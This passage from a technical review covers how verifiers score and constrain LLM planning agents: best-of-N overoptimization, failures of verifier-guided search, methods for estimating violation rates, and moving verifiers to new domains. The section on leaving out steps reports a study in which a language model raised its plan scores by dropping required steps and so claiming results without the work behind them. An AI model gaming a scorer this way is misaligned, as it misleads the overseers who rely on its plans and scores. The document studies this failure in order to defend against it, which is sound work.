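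Yu, Wu and Block (2026, *From Curiosity to Caution*) instead lower the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the scorer's internal representation of typical answers. When the prediction is far off, the answer is probably unlike anything the scorer can judge well, so the system subtracts a penalty. Each table cell gives Llama-3.2-3B's best accuracy at any N, in percent, then its accuracy at N = 512.

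| Tasks | Scorer alone | Scorer with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the decline everywhere but didn't eliminate it. On the two harder sets, the system did best when it ignored the scorer and chose the most typical answer, so using the scorer made the results worse there. The method is also poorly suited to enforcing a limit that the planner often breaks in the same way, because those plans are typical and the penalty won't catch them.

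Another option is to stop before the decline begins. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, calculates the best N from a sample of answers with both scores and true labels. Let u be an answer's position in the score ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and c(u) the true quality at that position. The expected quality of the best of N is

f(N) = ∫₀¹ c(u) · N uᴺ⁻¹ du,

and HedgeTune looks for the N at which this stops rising. For the three kinds of plan at the start of this section, the answer is N = 4. In a test where Khalaf and colleagues made the scorer wrong about only the top 5% of answers, a related method, which chooses at random with odds that rise with the score, gave about 10% more true quality than best-of-N from around 50 candidates onwards.

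f(N) can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one, whatever the true quality looks like. Suppose only the plans between the 30th and 90th percentiles of the score, and those in the top 0.1%, keep the limit. The highest-scoring of N plans then keeps the limit 60% of the time at N = 1, 72% at N = 2, 5% at N = 50 and 63% at N = 1,000. The claim does hold for best-of-N if true quality rises with the score and then falls, without rising again. Engineers can't assume that quality follows this pattern, so they should measure compliance at the N they plan to use.

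These remedies apply to finished answers, but a search that scores partial solutions can also fail by discarding every good one. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and drops the low-scoring ones after each step. They counted a problem as solved if any of the finished solutions was correct. On the hardest level of one mathematics benchmark, DeepSeekMath 7B with a trained verifier solved 7 percentage points more problems than plain sampling when each method produced one solution. When each produced 32, it solved 24 points fewer, or 33 points fewer if the training data had left out problems of that difficulty.

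In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the model had produced a partial solution that could have led to the right answer, but the verifier discarded it. In preliminary tests, two ways of relying less on the verifier helped. Plain sampling with many samples is useful only if something can then identify the correct solution, so this result favours generating varied plans and checking them with a sound verifier at the end.

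### Raising the score by leaving out a step

A travel plan can meet a $2,000 cap by leaving out the flight home. *Win by Silence* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) examines this kind of failure in 26 plans for business ventures. It is a small study by one independent researcher, who is developing a commercial version of the proposed remedy.

Each step i in these plans has a cost cᵢ and a probability of success pᵢ, and the finished venture has a value V. The scorer works backwards from the end:

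Rᵢ = −cᵢ + pᵢRᵢ₊₁, with Rₙ = V.

For example, a company plans to build a product, get it approved and launch it. Each step costs $1 million, the chances of success are 80%, 50% and 80%, and the venture is worth $10 million if all three succeed. The plan scores $1 million. If the company deletes the approval step from the plan, the score rises to $4.6 million, although it still needs the approval. In general, deleting step k changes the score by

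(p₀ × … × pₖ₋₁) · [cₖ + (1 − pₖ)Rₖ₊₁].

Deleting a step removes its deduction from the score and the risk of failing at it, but keeps the value of everything that follows. The first and last steps of each plan had to stay, which left 57 possible deletions. Of these, 27 raised the score, including at least one in every plan.

A language model then revised each plan five times, with only the score as feedback. It was told that it could remove steps, but not that doing so could raise the score. In 21 of the 26 cases, it found a higher-scoring plan that claimed a result without including the work needed to reach it. It made a real improvement, with nothing missing, in only one case.

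In another run, a program refused to score incomplete plans and listed what was missing. Genuine improvements rose from 1 to 13 of 26 cases. The model's next revision was complete after 47 of 54 refusals. But in 17 of the 26 cases, the model still produced an incomplete plan that would have outscored the original, and ten revisions passed the program's check despite skipping a step. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from withholding the score and how much from listing what was missing.

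Asking a language model to compare the plans didn't solve the problem. The model judged the full plan more complete in all 26 pairs, but still judged the shortened plan better in all 26. "Genuine" here means only that a plan passed the program's completeness rules. Manchuliantsau didn't test whether any of the plans would work, and other scoring formulas may not reward omissions as much.

### How to test a system before relying on it

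The test needs a second check that is never used to select plans, such as a larger set of software tests, a program with access to more data, or a person. Engineers should also keep this check out of training, prompt-writing and the choice of thresholds, or they will gradually fit the system to the check's mistakes too.

They can then generate a large pool of plans for each task, score every plan and run the second check on all of them. One pool is enough to estimate the violation rate at every N up to its size. If the pool has M plans, sorted from the lowest score to the highest, the plan in position i wins in a random group of N with probability

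C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up these probabilities for the violating plans gives the expected violation rate. If a pool has four plans and only the top-scoring one breaks the limit, the rate is 25% at N = 1, 50% at N = 2, 75% at N = 3 and 100% at N = 4. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both used an estimator of this kind, which is much less noisy than drawing new groups for each N.

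The next step is to plot the violation rate and the average score against N, the number of candidate plans, going well past the number the system will use. If both rise together, the system is selecting plans that the verifier has mistakenly scored highly. Hard tasks should be plotted separately, since the problems in Stroebl and colleagues' coding tests and in Yu, Li and Wang's searches were worse on hard tasks.

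People should also read some of the plans, mainly the winners. In the example at the start of this section, a random sample of 20 plans would probably contain none of the violations that the scorer misses, but about 13 of 20 winners at N = 100 would break the limit. If reviewers find no violations in 60 randomly chosen winners, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of winners break the limit. They should look for missing steps and for costs that fall outside the rule, as well as for plain violations. This review is still needed at larger N. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that measured accuracy was higher under automatic marking than under manual marking at every N it tested.

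Once the system starts carrying out plans, engineers can compare their predicted effects with the actual ones. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, built a similar comparison into training. They had a fixed model attempt each task with and without a planner's written reasoning, then multiplied a quality rating of the reasoning by the change in the success rate. Reasoning rated 0.9 that raised success from 40% to 50% received 0.09 from this part of the reward, and well-written reasoning that made no difference received nothing. Engineers can use the same comparison in testing to find plans that the verifier scores highly but that don't help.

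For a spending cap, the comparison should cover the chosen plans separately, because selection can bias even accurate predictions. Suppose ten itineraries would each really cost $2,000, and the agent's estimates are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $100. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about $154 too low on average, and the lowest of 100 about $251 too low. An agent that always books the itinerary with the lowest estimate will tend to overspend, and by more as the number of itineraries grows. Getting a fresh quote for the winning itinerary before paying removes this bias, provided the new quote doesn't repeat the old error.

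## Moving a verifier to a new domain

The airline's verifier makes the agent confirm a customer's identity before it changes a booking. If the company wants to use this verifier elsewhere, the amount of work depends on what is changing:

- New cases in the same domain: the airline adds routes, or raises the largest refund its agent may give from $200 to $300.
- A new environment with the same actions: the airline buys a smaller carrier whose booking system offers the same tools but holds different data.
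- A new domain with similar rules: the company opens hotels, where an agent must also confirm identities first, but with tools that change stays instead of flights.
- A new kind of limit: the airline wants to cap the compensation its agent pays out each month, and so far the verifier has checked only the order of steps.

The table shows what engineers would have to redo for each kind of verifier.

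| Change | Program | Trained scorer | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | Update any numbers in the rules | Nothing, unless errors rise | Update any numbers in the rules |
| New environment, same actions | Check that each action still has the effects described | Adjust the threshold; retrain if errors stay high | Update the background information |
| New domain, similar rules | Describe the new actions and match them to the rules | Label plans from the new domain and probably retrain | Rewrite the rules with the new tools' names |
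| New kind of limit | Write new rules, sometimes in another notation, and supply any missing data | Label plans for the new limit and retrain | Write the rule in words |

Any of these changes also requires measuring the errors again. Even a verifier with fixed error rates will let through more violations if the planner breaks the limit more often in the new setting. A constraint weight that LARA calculated from one set of requests may also be too low for another.

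### New cases and new environments

The Game of 24, the arithmetic puzzle from Stechly and colleagues' tests, can be changed to ask for 28 or 30 instead of 24. This is about the smallest possible change to a limit, and a program that checks answers needs only one new number. In *Breaking the Self-Evaluation Barrier*, Shao, You and colleagues tested how the change affects language models that judge their own progress. The model proposed calculations and rated how promising the remaining numbers looked, and a search continued from the best-rated sets of numbers. They compared this with their own method, in which a program rejects illegal moves and the search learns from practice problems which positions lead to the target. The table gives the percentage of problems solved for each target.

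| Model | Model rates its own progress | Program checks, search learns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30 / 0 / 0 | 57 / 44 / 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 / 0 / 26 | 56 / 49 / 55 |
| GPT-4o | 81 / 47 / 67 | 77 / 43 / 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86 / 36 / 66 | 93 / 56 / 70 |

Shao and colleagues suggest that the models had seen so much about the Game of 24 online that they could rate positions in that game without being able to look ahead in general. This is convincing for GPT-3.5-turbo, which solved no problems with its own ratings once the target changed, while the other method lost much less. The explanation fits GPT-4o-mini less well, since it also dropped to zero at 28 but did almost as well at 30 as at 24. It is weakest for GPT-4o, which lost 34 points with both methods when the target changed from 24 to 28 and did better with its own ratings in all three games. Something else must explain much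 of GPT-4o's decline. The puzzles may have been harder, since those for 24 came from a website and the others from a random generator, or GPT-4o may have proposed worse calculations for an unfamiliar target. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

A program's description of what actions do can be wrong in a new environment. *SAGE* tests for this by running its rule-based gate for household robots in 70 computer-generated houses that had not been used before. It keeps the same prompts, stored examples and rules, which take up about 250 lines of code. One rule lets the robot pick up an object only if it has found the object and isn't holding anything. In the new houses, 98.5% of the steps in the robot's plans satisfied the rules.

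That figure measures whether the plans followed the rules. Because the same rules produced the score, it could not reveal a mistake in them. If one of the new houses had a locked cupboard and the rules did not cover locks, a plan to open it would have counted as valid.

A test on VirtualHome, a separate household benchmark with its own simulation and scoring, avoids this problem. With its code unchanged, the gate raised the share of plans that could run by 3.6 or 3.7 percentage points for planners of 7 and 3 billion parameters. For a planner of 14 billion parameters, the share fell by 1.5 points. The largest planner made fewer mistakes for the gate to catch, so any wrong rejections would have had a larger effect on the result.

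Trained scorers also have to work on new cases. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) tests household robots in unfamiliar rooms and with unfamiliar instructions. An instruction might replace "a banana" with "a yellow curved fruit", or add a third object to a two-object task. The paper's system, VEGAS, samples 16 possible actions at each step. A verifier judges each action five times, and the robot carries out the action with the most favourable verdicts.

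The planner and the verifier both started as the same small open model. To train the verifier, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 rewrite successful runs to include mistakes, such as reaching for a tennis racket before finding it, and explain what was wrong. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Benchmark and base model | Planner alone | With untrained verifier | With trained verifier |
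|---|---|---|---|
| LangR, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65 | 64 | 71 |
| EB-ALFRED, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 44 | 44 | 49 |
| EB-ALFRED, Gemma-3-4B | 48 | 48 | 51 |

Sampling many actions was not enough because the untrained verifier couldn't tell which ones were good. Training also worked with a much smaller teacher. When Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the mistakes instead of o3, the robot still completed 69% of the LangR tasks. With the trained Qwen verifier, success on long EB-ALFRED tasks rose from 22% to 34%, but it fell from 48% to 41% on tasks that describe objects by their appearance.

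The trained verifier also transferred to planners that had not contributed to its training. It raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 30% to 38% and that of InternVL-3.5-38B from 24% to 35%. A company might therefore be able to keep its verifier when it replaces its planner.

VEGAS provides less evidence about moving between domains. Singhi and colleagues trained each verifier on runs from the same benchmark they later tested it on, and they didn't try the LangR verifier on EB-ALFRED or the reverse. The verifiers also judged whether an action helped with the task, not whether it respected a limit.

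### Similar rules in a new domain

The closest test of moving a verifier from flights to hotels was done on websites. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, trained PolicyGuard-4B, a small language model that takes a rule and a list of an agent's actions and classifies whether the actions break the rule. The training data began with 733 runs by one agent on five simulated websites: a shop, its administration pages, a discussion forum, a map and the code-sharing site GitLab. GPT-4o wrote two or three rules for each run, such as a ban on clicking "Delete" without an earlier confirmation. A larger open model then labelled combinations of rules and runs, imitating human labels on a sample. The final dataset has almost 60,000 combinations.

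To test transfer, the researchers trained the verifier on four sites and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each site in turn. Average accuracy was 93.3% on new examples from the four training sites and 90.8% on the site left out.

This 2.5-point drop comes from comparing different websites, so it mixes the effect of transfer with differences in difficulty. A fairer comparison keeps the site the same and changes only whether the training included it. Wen and colleagues' analysis of errors in their main test allows this comparison for four of the five sites.

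| Site | Accuracy with the site in training | Accuracy with the site left out |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| Forum | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| GitLab | 91.1% | 91.2% |
| Map | 94.0% | 90.2% |

By this measure, leaving a site out of the training data clearly lowered the verifier's accuracy only on the map, the site least like the others. Accuracy on the shop even rose, perhaps because the two tests used different samples, or because the shop's administration pages stayed in the training data. Moving the verifier to a similar website seems to have little effect on its accuracy.

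The rules were less new than the websites, because the same process generated all the rules and they all consisted of obligations, bans, required sequences and conditions. One model also labelled most of the examples, so PolicyGuard-4B may have partly learned that model's labelling patterns, which would be the same on any site. When people relabelled 287 examples, their labels matched the originals 89.8% of the time. If the same rate held on the left-out sites, a verifier that matched the original labels 90.8% of the time could match human labels anywhere from about 81% to 99% of the time, depending on how many of the original labelling errors it repeated.

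Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed violations from wrongly rejected compliant runs. In the main test, 90.3% of PolicyGuard-4B's errors were missed violations. About 42% of the examples in the full dataset are violations, and if the test set has the same share, the verifier missed about 19% of them while wrongly rejecting only 1.5% of the compliant runs. An engineer who read "90% accurate" might expect a false acceptance rate of 10%, about half this estimate. Wen and colleagues don't report this breakdown for the left-out sites.

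In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved a verifier between domains that differ more. They took successful runs from mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and household tasks, then inserted three types of error: mistakes that ruin the task, wasted steps, and carrying on when the task is impossible or already finished. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to detect faulty runs and find the first faulty step. They trained one version without household tasks, and the table shows how each version did on those tasks. Both missed errors and false alarms lower the F1 score. An error counts as located only if the verifier names the right step and roughly describes what is wrong with it.

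| Training | Detecting faulty runs (F1) | Locating the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 11.5% |
| The four other domains | 83.1 | 38.3% |
| All five domains | 83.8 | 52.5% |

Error detection transferred almost completely. The 0.7-point difference is too small to mean much, since adding 10,000 examples to a training set of 50,000 lowered the overall F1 score by 3.5 points. The ability to locate errors transferred much less well. In a generate-and-test loop, a verifier moved this way might therefore reject mostly the right plans but give the planner worse reasons, so the planner would need more attempts.

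Household tasks are very different from mathematics, but the same procedure inserted the same three types of error in every domain, and artificial errors may share features that natural ones lack. TrajAD's errors are also mostly failures to do the task well. Few resemble violations of a rule that a company sets for its own reasons, so the result is little evidence of how a verifier would handle spending caps or identity checks.

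A verifier written as a program needs a description of the new domain's actions, for instance in a new PDDL domain file, instead of retraining. SAGE also tests a method for learning each action's requirements automatically. The method records the situation before each attempted action and whether the action succeeded, then infers which facts must always be true for success. It recovered 14 of the 16 hand-written rules in the original houses and 13 of 16 in the computer-generated ones. In ALFWorld, a text-based household game with some different actions, the learned rules scored 0.89 on held-out data.

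A verifier that lacks a requirement will accept plans it should reject, so three missing rules out of 16 could matter a great deal if one of them concerned a dangerous action. In tests of SAGE, deleting rules at random made the gate worse only gradually. That is reassuring for robots whose failed actions do little harm, but for a hard constraint, an engineer would still need to read the learned rules and add the missing ones.

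### A new kind of limit

This way of learning rules works only for limits that the environment enforces. A robot that tries to put a cup into a closed cupboard fails, and the failure appears in the log. But when an airline's agent changes Ben's flight after confirming only Ana's identity, the booking system may well accept the change. The log then shows a successful action, so the method would produce no rule against it. Likewise, a payment that exceeds a monthly cap on compensation goes through like any other. Someone has to write such limits down or label examples that break them before a verifier can enforce them.

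None of the transfer tests above held out an entire kind of limit. However, Wen and colleagues did test some existing verifiers on rules they were not built for, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which detect harmful content. On the website rules, Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 were each right about 42% of the time, the same as a verifier that calls every run a violation. Llama Guard 2 was right 57.5% of the time, almost exactly the same as a verifier that never reports a violation. In Wen and colleagues' example, an agent breaks a shopper's rules by buying more than one cake and spending over $200. Neither action is harmful in the ordinary sense, so a detector of harmful content would not be expected to flag them.

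General-purpose language models did much better without any training for the task. Llama 3.3 70B was right 90.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 89.8% and Gemma 3 12B 89.6%, close to the 90.1% of PolicyGuard-4B after training. Qwen3-4B, the model from which the researchers built PolicyGuard-4B, was right only 69.0% of the time before training. VEGAS's untrained verifiers had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, so they may have failed as much because of their size as because of their lack of training. All of these models are now well behind the best, and current models would probably need even less help.

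A language model that reads the rule is the easiest verifier to move to a new kind of limit, but it is slower. In Wen and colleagues' tests, PolicyGuard-4B took 22.5 milliseconds per check, Llama 3.3 70B took 305 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 1,238. Language models also still make arithmetic errors when they verify a new rule, so a program is better for the compensation cap. That program needs the running total of payments, which a verifier for the order of steps didn't have to look up.

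The design of a trained scorer also affects how well it transfers to new domains. VEGAS's verifiers do not take a rule as input, so changing what they enforce requires retraining. PolicyGuard-4B receives the rule as text along with the actions, so an engineer can give it any kind of rule, but it is unknown whether it would apply an unfamiliar kind correctly. One way to find out would be to train it without rules about totals, then test it only on those. Its errors suggest totals would be difficult. It was wrong on 10.0% of runs with more than nine steps and 8.4% of shorter ones, and Wen and colleagues think limits on totals that build up over many actions are part of the reason.

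### Training the limit into the planner instead

A company could do without a separate verifier when its agent runs, and train the planner to respect limits. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, do this with a reward that has two parts:

R(x, y) = R_task(x, y) + α · KL(π(y | x) ‖ π(y | x without the constraints)).

R_task is 1 if plan y succeeds on request x and 0 if it doesn't. The other part of the reward, weighted by α, measures how much the model's probabilities change when the researchers delete the constraints from the request. A model that ignores a budget writes the same plan with or without it, so this part is zero.

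The second part of CARL's reward encourages a model to react to a limit, even if it reacts to a budget by spending more. Only the task reward favours compliance, and it comes from the benchmark's own scoring program, so CARL still needs a verifier during training. It also needs a small α. On Blocksworld, CARL did better than ordinary reinforcement learning with α between 0.001 and 0.005, but far worse at 0.01.

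The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, completed before training, after ordinary reinforcement learning, and after CARL. TripCraft is a harder travel benchmark built from real data. WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | Ordinary training | CARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | TravelPlanner | 2.2 | 45.0 | 56.1 |
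| TravelPlanner | TripCraft | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Blocksworld | Blocksworld | 31.2 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| Blocksworld | ALFWorld | 21.9 | 18.8 | 21.1 |
| Blocksworld | WebShop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

CARL worked well on the tasks it trained for, with only 45 training examples from TravelPlanner. The evidence is weak for Qi and colleagues' conclusion that what it learned also carries over to other tasks. The ALFWorld and WebShop percentages are all consistent with a sample of 128 tasks. If that was the sample size, CARL and the untrained model differ by a single task on each benchmark. Neither benchmark has explicit constraints, so the results also don't show whether the planner would respect a new limit.

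The TripCraft results are more informative. The share of plans that met all the user's stated requirements rose from 14.8% to 25.7%, so the planner learned something about limits that applied to new trips. But almost every plan still failed some other check. A sound verifier could block those plans and still yield few successful ones. If 1.1% of proposals pass, ten independent attempts produce a passing plan at most about 10% of the time.

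Changing a limit can also take more time and computation when it is part of the planner. An engineer can change a cap from $2,000 to $2,500 in a program in a few seconds. On Blocksworld, CARL's training took 150 steps of about 446 seconds each, or almost 19 hours on eight A100 processors. A planner trained with CARL wouldn't need retraining for a new amount, because each request includes the cap, but it probably would for a new domain.

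Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, found an even sharper drop. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, on 40,000 problems and plans from ten standard planning domains. The trained model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains, but for none of 500 problems in two other domains, Rover and Briefcase.

The researchers also trained a version with rewards from VAL, the plan validator. The reward was 1 for a plan that reached the goal, 0.1 for a plan that missed the goal but had only possible steps, −0.1 for a plan with an impossible step, and 0 for an unreadable plan. This version scored 78.1% in the familiar domains and again 0% in the new ones.

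VAL could judge plans for Rover and Briefcase without training because it reads a file that describes each domain's actions. It rejected the planner's plans because they were invalid, and would have accepted a valid one. The planner failed to transfer. Its plans in the new domains were readable and seldom contained impossible steps, but they looped or wandered without reaching the goal. The small reward for possible steps doesn't seem to be the cause, since the version trained without VAL's rewards did the same.

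Changing the names in a problem also affected the planner, but it doesn't affect VAL's result as long as the names are changed consistently. When Belcamino and colleagues replaced all the names with arbitrary symbols, in both training and testing, the planner's average score in the familiar domains fell from 82.9% to 71.4%. In the Maintenance domain, its score fell from 98% to 0%.

The model failed completely in new domains, probably because it was small and narrowly trained. Much larger models handle unfamiliar names well. In La Malfa and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld problems on its own. Even so, engineers moving a system to a new domain should test the planner separately from the verifier.

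### Checking the verifier before relying on it

Moving a verifier starts with people labelling plans from the new domain. At least two people should label some of the same plans, because their disagreements show where the rule is unclear. Ambiguous rules caused many of the disagreements when Wen and colleagues had people relabel their data. It is better to rewrite such a rule before measuring how well a verifier applies it. If a language model translated the rule into a formula, someone should also test the formula on a few plans that ought to fail.

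The same labelled plans, if sampled correctly, can be used to estimate the verifier's error rates and the planner's violation rate. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 plans in the new domain, the verifier rejects 1,000, and people label 200 rejected plans and 200 accepted ones.

| Verdict | Plans | Labelled | Violations found | Estimated violations in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 800 |
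| Accepted | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 180 |

The planner's estimated violation rate is 980 in 10,000, or 9.8%. The verifier accepted 180 of the 980 violating plans, a false acceptance rate of 18%, and rejected 200 of the 9,020 compliant ones, a false rejection rate of 2.2%. Pooling the 400 labelled plans without adjusting for the size of each group would give a false acceptance rate of 4 in 164, or 2.4%, and make the verifier look far safer than it is.

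The estimate is still rough. With 4 violations among 200 accepted plans, the true share could easily be between 0.5% and 5%, so the false acceptance rate could be between 6% and 36%. Extra labelling should go mostly to accepted plans, because each violation found there represents 45 others. If people label 1,000 accepted plans and find 20 violations, the range for the false acceptance rate narrows to about 12% to 26%.

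The next step is to recalibrate the verifier. For a trained scorer, engineers can choose a new passing score using half of the labelled plans and measure the error rates on the other half. If no passing score gives acceptable error rates, the scorer needs training on plans from the new domain, and its error rates then need to be measured on plans not used in that training. For a language model, engineers can reword the rules that cause the most errors. For a program, they should look for actions that nobody has matched to a rule, like the airline's tool for changing an email address. If the system uses a constraint weight, they need to recalculate it using the new requests.

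The verifier should then run without enforcement for a while, as in Google's dry-run mode. This shows how it handles real requests without blocking valid plans that it wrongly rejects. Violations also go through, so where a mistake would be serious or permanent, engineers can use a copy of the system with test data or have a person approve each plan.

Only a run with enforcement shows how the planner reacts to a rejection. Its next proposal may be better, or may break the rule in a way the verifier misses. Wen and colleagues also tried PolicyGuard-4B on a working web agent, where it blocked each suspected violation and made the agent try again. It caught 72% of the violating proposals, compared with roughly 81% of the violations in recorded runs. The share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule rose from 10.20% to 16.33%. That gain is uncertain, because the percentages would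 fit an increase from 5 to 8 tasks out of 49. Still, the lower catch rate is a reason to measure again once blocking begins.

Engineers can limit the risk by turning on enforcement for a small share of requests first. They should count how many tasks the agent completes within the limits, how many it abandons after a rejection and how many compliant plans the verifier blocks. People should also keep labelling a few accepted plans each week, and label a larger sample whenever the company installs a new planner, even if the verifier and its rules stay the same.
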